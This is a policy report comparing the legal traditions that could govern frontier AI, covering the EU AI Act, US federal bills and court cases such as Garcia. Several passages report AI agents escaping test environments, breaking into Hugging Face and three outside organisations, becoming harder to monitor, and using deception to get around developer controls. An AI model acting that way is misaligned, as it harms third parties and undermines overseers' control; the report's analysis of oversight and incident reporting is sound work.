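# Which regulatory tradition fits frontier AI: product safety, labour automation or media law

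## What changes when AI is called a product, a worker or a publisher

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Legislatures and courts mostly deal with it through existing law. They borrow from safety rules for machinery and medicines, liability for defective goods, press and broadcasting law, and employment law, and some would rather leave AI to the general rules that cover any technology. Each of these bodies of law was developed for a different kind of thing, so a government that chooses one also adopts a view of what AI is.

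*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number from the year before. Almost 150 became law. The paper notes that the press calls all of these bills "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes, biased decision systems or rogue AI.

A New Jersey bill illustrates how much the category can matter. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that Assembly Bill A5607 would classify AI chatbots as consumer products, whereas AI companies generally call them services, platforms or tools. Providers would have a duty to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users, and would be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. This would make an injured user's case much easier without any change to the chatbot itself. The bill's sponsors introduced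 it in October 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-November.

### What a classification decides

A legal category determines who owes a duty, to whom, when the duty applies, what someone must prove, and which authority enforces it.

Legal responsibility usually falls on either the developer, which trains a model, or the deployer, which puts it to use. A bank that runs its customer service on another firm's model is a deployer. OpenAI is both, since it trains models and runs ChatGPT. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the supply chain into seven stages, from chip makers to end users.

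Rules can apply before harm occurs (ex ante), as with approval and testing, or after it (ex post), as with damages and fines. An ex ante rule burdens everyone, including the makers of harmless systems, and needs a regulator who knows what to look for. An ex post rule needs a victim who can prove the cause of the harm and a defendant with enough money to pay.

Someone who sues over an injury normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which New Jersey's bill would apply, the maker pays for the harm however careful it was.

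AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, make it harder to say who did something. In the summer of 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled that a person, not an agentic tool, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt remarks in its account of the ruling that the hard part is working out which person.

### One answer under three bodies of law

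Suppose a clinic replaces the nurses on its telephone advice line with a chatbot licensed from an AI company. A caller asks how much of a painkiller he can take. The chatbot tells him he can take twice the safe dose, and he does so and ends up in hospital.

| | A product defect | A publication | The work of a replaced employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The AI company, perhaps also the maker of a component | Whoever counts as the speaker or publisher of the words | The clinic, as employer |
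| To whom | The patient | The patient, if free-speech law leaves room for a duty at all | The nurses |
| When | Before sale (safety checks) and after injury (damages) | Mostly after publication | Mostly before the jobs go (notice, bargaining) |
| What someone must prove | A defect, an injury and a link between them | That the words fall outside the protection of free speech, and usually fault as well | That the clinic skipped the notice or the talks it owed |
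| Who enforces | Courts and safety regulators | Courts, and media regulators for broadcasting | Courts, labour authorities and unions |

The mistake about the dose matters only in the first two columns. The nurses would have the same complaint against a chatbot that gave perfect advice. The patient could try a different argument based on employment. An employer is ordinarily liable for its staff's careless mistakes, so he might ask a court to treat the chatbot as if it were one of the nurses. It is hard to say whether a court would agree.

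Lawyers are already arguing over whether AI is a product or a publication. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide after sexualized conversations with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot on Character.AI, and his mother sued. In May 2025 the trial judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let her product claims proceed. The law firm Winston & Strawn notes that the judge also kept Google in the case as a possible component manufacturer, because the complaint alleged that Google had contributed technology and infrastructure.

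The defendants had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech under the US Constitution, barred the suit. The judge said she was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech organisation, calls her analysis cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, takes the view that the First Amendment does protect what chatbots generate. It says that, if so, most injury claims, including negligence, would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. Even if the chatbot is treated as a product, the family still has to prove what caused the suicide, which many things can influence.

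*Garcia* produced no final judgment, only one trial judge's refusal to decide the speech question early in the case. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several such suits, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

### The four traditions

Product safety law puts the burden on the maker. Before sale, the maker may have to show through a conformity assessment that the product meets legal safety requirements, and it may have to pay compensation if the product injures someone. The injured person can base a claim on a fault in one item or on a design defect, which affects the whole product line. The European Union's AI Act borrows a good deal from this tradition.

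Media law starts from the freedom to speak and makes exceptions, such as defamation or the conditions of a broadcasting licence. For online services, it adds rules about content that other people provide. The main US rule is Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields a service from liability as the publisher of what its users post. Europe has gone further towards requiring large services to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks to society as a whole.

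Labour law protects the people whose work a machine takes over or directs. Its tools include notice before layoffs, retraining and collective bargaining, and a tax on automation is proposed every few years. AI has led to few new labour laws so far. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which extends artists' publicity rights to AI-generated copies of their voices, and they think broader legislation is unlikely in the near future.

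A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads through most of the economy and changes how many industries work. People who put AI in this class usually want to regulate its uses rather than the technology itself, so that medical law would govern AI in clinics and banking law would govern it in banks. In the United States, they often also want federal law to override state law, which is called preemption, so that fifty states don't each write their own AI rules.

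### Six test cases

The traditions are easier to compare on fixed facts. These six situations are hard in different ways.

- **Case A.** A chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide. Besides the Setzer suit there is *Raine*, in which the plaintiffs plead strict product liability against OpenAI, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts.
- **Case B.** An unreleased model, under test at its developer, breaks into another company's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents of roughly this kind in 2026, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability.
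- **Case C.** A firm stops hiring because agents do the entry-level work. It dismisses nobody, so there is no layoff for anyone to contest.
- **Case D.** A model helps someone prepare a violent attack. Three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University make this allegation about ChatGPT.
- **Case E.** An assistant that hundreds of millions of people use gives politically slanted answers. No single answer has to be false, or to injure anyone.
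- **Case F.** A developer automates its own research, so that each model helps to build the next. This is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, and no customer need ever touch the models involved.

In cases A and D, an injured person or a bereaved family can sue. Lawsuits work poorly in C and E because the loss is spread thinly or falls on people who are hard to identify, such as those who were not hired. In B and F the developer has sold nothing, so rules that take effect at the point of sale fit poorly.

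In Case D, both sides' arguments already depend on whether ChatGPT is a product and whether its answers are protected speech. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports OpenAI's position that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses facts it supplied, and that ChatGPT is not a product. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers a widow's argument that the First Amendment does not shield the company from her suit.

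### What scholars say about the analogies

Lawyers often reason by analogy, especially in common-law courts. In *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas reviews 55 metaphors for AI, sorting them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. He also notes which issues each metaphor brings to policymakers' attention. Calling AI another IT product draws attention to procurement and product safety, calling it a "labor substitute" to retraining and compensation, and calling it "the new electricity" to wide use across sectors and inequality.

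Maas finds that metaphors influence five things: what engineers invent, what academics study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers see their options, and how legislatures and courts respond. The last is the easiest to observe. In copyright suits against the makers of image generators, plaintiffs called the models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and resemble an art inspector who takes every possible measurement, in which case training might be lawful. In censorship cases in the mid-2000s, US courts tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials.

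Maas does not want to abolish these analogies. He thinks an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. But he warns that the product analogy can leave out risks that arise during development, which is when cases B and F take place.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) is more critical. It describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers classify AI as a product, platform, infrastructure or general-purpose technology because each label lets them reuse familiar doctrine, and the result is "an incoherent patchwork of regulatory approaches". Each label leaves something out. The platform analogy leads to individual rights such as transparency and redress, which do little about effects on public debate as a whole (case E). The general-purpose analogy directs scrutiny to particular uses, after the developer has already decided what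 the model can do. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, without giving them personhood.

Their comparison with cryptocurrency suggests that the charge of incoherence is a bit too strong. US authorities treat digital assets as property for income tax, as commodities for one regulator and, if they pass a certain test, as securities. This is untidy, but a tax office and a market regulator have different jobs, and an owner can obey both. Multiple labels do real damage when one cancels another, or when every authority assumes that the matter belongs to somebody else. The fight over product and speech in *Garcia* is an example of the first problem, and Case F may be an example of the second.

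Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, think that lawmakers should decide what kind of entity an AI system is before writing rules for it. Western law classifies entities as either things or persons, and product liability assumes that the manufacturer controls the thing, which becomes less true as a system adapts after sale. They propose three tiers: stricter product liability for self-contained systems, duties of care for companions and tutors, and a qualified legal personhood for the most deeply integrated agents. They report the standard objection to personhood, that it would let people avoid responsibility by shifting it to a machine. Idaho and Utah have already declared that AI is not a legal person.

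Curl and Rozenshtein work in the opposite order, starting with the harm and then looking for the actor best placed to prevent it. This seems more practical for the test cases. In case B, we don't need to know what sort of entity the model is to see that its developer was running the test and could have cut the internet connection.

### Does the framing change what people want?

Framing matters while voters and legislators are still deciding how to regulate AI. Once a judge has ruled that a chatbot is a product, the ruling holds whatever the public thinks. It is fairly clear that people use frames to make sense of AI. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 57 AI professionals and analysed millions of news articles and social media posts. They found frames ranging from passive tool to humanlike coworker, and people who used these frames to decide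 who was responsible for what. An experiment is needed to find out whether changing the frame also changes people's views on policy.

Wording alone seems to have little effect on public opinion of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave US participants seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written in either human-like or neutral language. They surveyed participants before and after on responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. With the two technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on every outcome except one, where it was inconclusive. Another group, who read articles about catastrophic risk, became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but blamed developers for harm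 about as much as before. The analysis covered 815 people in a single sitting, so years of exposure to human-like descriptions of AI could still have an effect.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes a smaller experiment whose results weakly suggest the opposite. In it, 122 students read about a fictional "Dr. A.I." whose dangerous cold cure put people in hospital. One version made the AI the grammatical agent ("made an error"), and the other made it an instrument of the company. Students with little experience of AI held it more responsible in the agent version (p = 0.032). The statistical model also showed less blame for the company in that version. But the company's raw average was slightly higher there, 72 against 69 out of 100, so a defence lawyer should not rely much on this finding.

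Arguments change people's views of AI more than vocabulary does. An earlier survey experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found more support for AI among people who read a "social progress" frame than among those who read a "Pandora's box" frame, while pictures made no difference. The largest test, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents read either nothing or a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, about lost jobs and worse conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

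These statements contained predictions and policy promises, so they were very different from a bare label like "product" or "publisher". They also had a less clear effect on which policy readers wanted than on whether readers wanted one. Pessimistic readers supported a robot tax more than optimistic readers did, but all three statements, including the optimistic one, raised support for redistribution by a similar amount.

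## Safety checks before a product is sold

Product safety law acts earlier than the other three traditions, before anyone may buy the lift, heart valve or airliner in question. (Compensation for people whom a product has already injured is a matter for separate law, in Europe the Product Liability Directive.)

Most of these regimes have the same seven steps. A simple example is the infusion pump, a hospital device that feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate.

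1. The maker states the intended purpose, say, giving fluids to adult hospital patients within a certain range of rates.
2. It analyses the hazards. The pump might deliver too much, let air into the line or lose power, and a tired nurse might type 50 instead of 5.0. For each hazard the maker estimates how likely and how bad it is. Then it changes the design, adds an alarm or, as a last resort, prints a warning.
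3. It looks up the technical standard, a document in which engineers have turned "safe" into things that a laboratory can measure, such as how far the flow may stray from the set rate.
4. It tests the pump against the standard, or pays a laboratory to do so.
5. It obtains a certificate or, for simpler products, signs a declaration of its own.
6. After sale, it collects complaints and reports serious incidents to a regulator.
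7. If the pump turns out to be dangerous, the maker recalls it, voluntarily or on the regulator's orders.

All the later steps depend on the first, because nobody can list a pump's hazards or pick a standard for it without knowing what the pump is for.

### Devices, drugs and aircraft

Safety checks vary a lot between industries. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. EU conformity assessment covers products as different as toys and pacemakers.

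| | EU conformity assessment | US drug approval | US aircraft certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The maker; an outside certifier checks riskier products | The company, in trials on patients; the FDA reviews the data | The manufacturer; the FAA oversees, but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff |
| Who bears the burden of proof | The maker, though a product that follows an official standard gets the benefit of the doubt | The company, which must show that the drug is safe and that it works | The manufacturer, which must show that the design meets the airworthiness rules |
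| What a change triggers | A new assessment, if the change is substantial | FDA approval for a new use or a major manufacturing change; a line in the annual report for a minor one | FAA approval of the changed design; a new type certificate if the change is extensive |

In all three systems the manufacturer does the testing, and they differ mainly in how closely the state checks its work. The FDA is the strictest. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, critics have claimed for decades that its stricter review, which dates from a 1962 law, created a "drug lag" that kept useful medicines from patients.

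The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk in the last row of the table. The FAA certified it as a variant of a 1960s design and left much of the checking to Boeing employees. New flight-control software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. AI developers change their models far more often than Boeing changes its aircraft.

Both American regimes also regulate testing. A drug company must file its test plans with the FDA before it gives a new drug to the first volunteer, and a prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before it flies.

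### The AI Act's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this method to software, sorting AI systems into four tiers. The top tier is banned practices, such as some kinds of manipulation and social scoring. The second is high-risk systems, which need a conformity assessment. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. Systems in the third tier only have to be disclosed as AI, and the Act places hardly any duties on the rest.

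Outside certifiers have a small part in this. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, notes that among the listed uses only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently call for them. The other providers on the list assess themselves. ("Provider" is the Act's word for roughly what this report calls a developer.)

The sorting depends on a system's intended purpose. The 2026 amendment clarifies that an AI system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property.

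Classifying AI systems by their intended purpose worked reasonably well for those on sale in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. A program that ranks job applicants or looks for tumours in scans has a specific purpose. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the same model could rank applicants, explain a scan and write a poem. Counting every possible use as its purpose would have put it in the high-risk tier with every other model of its kind, while accepting a company's label of "general assistance" would have put it near the lowest tier. Legislators eventually wrote a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

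Even systems with a clear purpose can be placed in the same risk category as very different ones. Ning and Ding point out that a companion robot that comforts a grieving child and an algorithm that suggests videos both count as limited risk.

### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, including with deliberate attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models against theft and intrusion.

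The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. A common estimate of that number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and roughly four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

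6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

That is over the threshold. With 8 trillion tokens, the same model would come to 9.6 × 10^24, just under it.

A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission keeps a public list of models classified as posing systemic risk and can amend the criteria as the technology develops.

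The computing threshold is crude, but regulators often use crude measures. US aviation rules, for example, sort aeroplanes partly by weight and number of seats. The threshold's main advantage is that a developer knows its computing budget before training starts, when nobody can yet say what the model will be able to do. The drawback is that better methods get more ability out of the same computation each year, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss more models that matter. It also relies on developers to report the figure themselves.

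Article 55 lets providers rely on a code of practice until an official standard exists. For now, that code is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, and Euronews (2026) reports that most leading Western labs signed but Meta did not. Signatories send the Commission a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release, according to the law firm BCLP. They don't have to wait for permission to release the model, whereas some bills in the US Congress would require it.

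### The dates now in force

The July 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed a large part of the Act. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

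| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; chatbots must tell users that they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material; machine-readable marks on the output of generators already on sale before August |
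| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added late, is in force, but conformity assessment for high-risk systems, the original core of the Act, is still at least a year away. For AI in machinery, the amendment leaves most of this assessment to machinery law.

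High-risk systems already on sale when the rules take effect can stay on sale without an assessment until their design changes significantly. But systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### What the AI Office has done

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and restrict access to the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

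The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

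Two incidents from the summer have since taken up much of the AI Office's attention. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

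The Office seems to be preparing for slow cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to ten years in total. But so far, all the publicly reported steps against model providers have been requests for information. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups urge the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask for the capacity to verify figures such as computing use.

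### Case D under the Act

Suppose the attack in Case D had happened in Lyon, and the gunman had planned it with a general-purpose chatbot. The chatbot's intended purpose, answering questions, is not on the high-risk list, so the chatbot would not have gone through a conformity assessment.

The systemic-risk duties don't fit much better. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists systemic risks that include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The risk must also be specific to highly capable models and able to spread at scale. Advice on when a building is crowded meets neither condition, since much weaker tools can give it. If the same man had asked for help with a pathogen, the provider would have had to test for that risk before release. The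 Act therefore covers the rarer and more catastrophic version of Case D and leaves the ordinary version mostly to the courts.

The new ban on sexual images shows another way to write such a rule. It applies to systems built to produce these images, and also to any system where they are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. That second test works for a model with no particular purpose. Safeguards must match the state of the art and account for users who try to get around them without much technical effort. Legislators could word a rule on planning attacks in much the same way, but it would be harder to apply. A reviewer can usually recognise a forbidden image, but may not be able to tell whether a question about ammunition comes from an attacker, a hunter or a novelist.

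### Standards, later abilities and recalls

Under aircraft certification standards, a failure that would destroy a large airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No comparable figure exists for a language model, and it isn't obvious what to count. A rate of dangerous answers per conversation means little unless we also know what the user could have found without the model.

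Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which presupposes that such protocols exist. The Code of Practice is a weaker substitute for an official standard. The European Parliament and Council note that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity, under which a provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. A signatory can offer the Code as evidence of compliance, but the AI Office can still disagree.

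A test can show that a model is able to do something, but showing that it isn't is much harder, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. A model's abilities also depend on what other companies connect to it after release, such as web access, a memory or a team of other agents. Medicines have a milder form of this problem, since a pill's chemistry stays the same after approval. Even so, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after FDA approval, because long-term users had more heart attacks and strokes.

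Ning and Ding propose repeating assessments after major software updates, after a period of use such as twelve months, and when users or outsiders report that people relate to the system in a new way. Repeat assessments would catch abilities that users discover, but they wouldn't reduce dangers that arise during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a cybersecurity test.

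If a dangerous ability is found only after a model's release, a regulator has to rely on recall. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall brings back what customers already have. For a model that runs on the company's own servers, the two are nearly the same, and the company can do both within hours by switching off access.

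A recall can do little once a developer has published a model's weights, the file of parameters that anyone can download and run. The Commission could order the developer and hosting sites to take the file down, but it could not reach copies on private computers, and nobody keeps a register of those copies as authorities do for cars. The safety of open models therefore depends almost entirely on checks before release, which have no agreed standard.

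### The Act as product law

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised this design in 2021, when the Act was still a draft. They objected that private standards bodies, in which the public has little say, would in practice decide what the Act's broad requirements mean, even where fundamental rights were at stake. Most providers of high-risk systems would then assess their own compliance, and the people affected would have no way to complain to a regulator. Whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly is partly a political question, unlike a pump's flow rate, which a laboratory can measure.

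The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a related criticism in 2022. As Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues summarise it, the institute argued that the Act concentrates duties at the point when a system enters the market, and does too little to cover the rest of the system's life or general-purpose AI sold as a service.

Defenders of the Act can reply that the EU had limited room for choice. Its treaties give it broad power to harmonise the rules of the single market. The Act and its 2026 amendment rest on that power, which the EU has used for decades through product law. The final text also addressed some of the objections. People can now complain to the AI Office, general-purpose models have their own chapter, and from December 2027 certain deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

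The objection about standards has held up best. Legislators made the high-risk rules depend on standards that private bodies had not yet written. The standards came late, and the EU postponed the rules for the listed uses by sixteen months. Self-assessment also remains the norm.

### Which incidents the regulator hears about

The duty to report incidents is the Act's version of monitoring after sale. As of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice adds deadlines. According to BCLP, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other incidents.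 They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

The duty covers only a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

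The shooting in Lyon might well qualify, because people died and "indirectly" is a broad word. The AI Office could then hear about an attack that no pre-market check had to cover.

In Case B, which is harder, an unreleased model breaks into another company's network and copies some passwords. Nobody is hurt and no power station stops, but it is unclear whether copying passwords counts as serious harm to property. If the developer stops the model before it takes anything, none of the four results has occurred, even if the escape was alarming.

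Article 55 also may not apply before a model is released, because it covers general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of these excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say that the Act therefore does not cover testing. But Article 55 also requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, which suggests that the Act does cover that stage. This requirement could, however, mean only that a provider must review how it built a model that it now sells. The exclusion does not apply to tests on a model already on the market.

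Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about it. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, nevertheless complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. OpenAI filed no formal report of a later incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesman confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to be reportable. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that, in practice, companies now decide how, when and what to report.

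In aviation, by contrast, airlines and manufacturers in the EU must report events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if everyone landed safely. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976. A similar rule for AI would cover any escape from a test environment, whether or not it caused damage, and would have to apply before release. It would also need a sensible definition of a near miss, or the AI Office would be overwhelmed by reports of harmless glitches.

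## United States bills to test, license or block frontier models

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI, but by the first week of December 2026 its members had proposed three measures that would let the federal government keep a dangerous model off the market: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds a similar structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations for advanced models, and the government could block the dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

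Under MONITOR, a developer would have to wait for approval before releasing a model, much as a drug company waits for the FDA. Under FRONTIER, as under the EU's Code of Practice, it could go ahead unless the government stepped in. The difference matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff. A licence requirement would then hold up the developer, but without one the public may get a model that nobody has checked properly.

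### How Congress got here

A 2024 U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review AI models, but it never became law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in mood to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed the national security risks of AI and tried to override state safety laws.

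On 4 June, Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the 269-page draft would have given a firm legal basis and $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Large developers would have had to write and follow a risk plan before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents. The draft counted developers as large if they had more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to a CQ Roll Call story on ArcaMax. Private auditors licensed by CAISI would have checked the developers. The penalty would have been $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

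The June draft dealt with near misses better than the EU's AI Act does. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, whereas state laws do. An escape from a test environment might have counted even if the model caused no harm. But the definition omitted a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, which the state laws include. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

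Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the first FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main duties as model cards (public descriptions of a model and its tests), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers from retaliation, as *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office explains, but the July bill had no such protection, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes.

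Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The bill's requirement is similar to the emergency stop that EU law requires on most machines, except that a government department could also order the shutdown.

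The OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face then gave Congress a concrete case. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take it up in September and add rules on keeping models contained. The bill was still pending in the committee that month, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

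The Senate was working on its own versions. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill from senators of both parties within days, and Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. A Senate draft from September would have given developers a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. Such a duty doesn't go out of date, because it doesn't depend on a list of tests. But a developer may learn what counted as reasonable only after something has gone wrong and a court or an agency reviews it.

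In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for addressing catastrophic risks and other harms. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a basis for action by both Congress and the executive branch.

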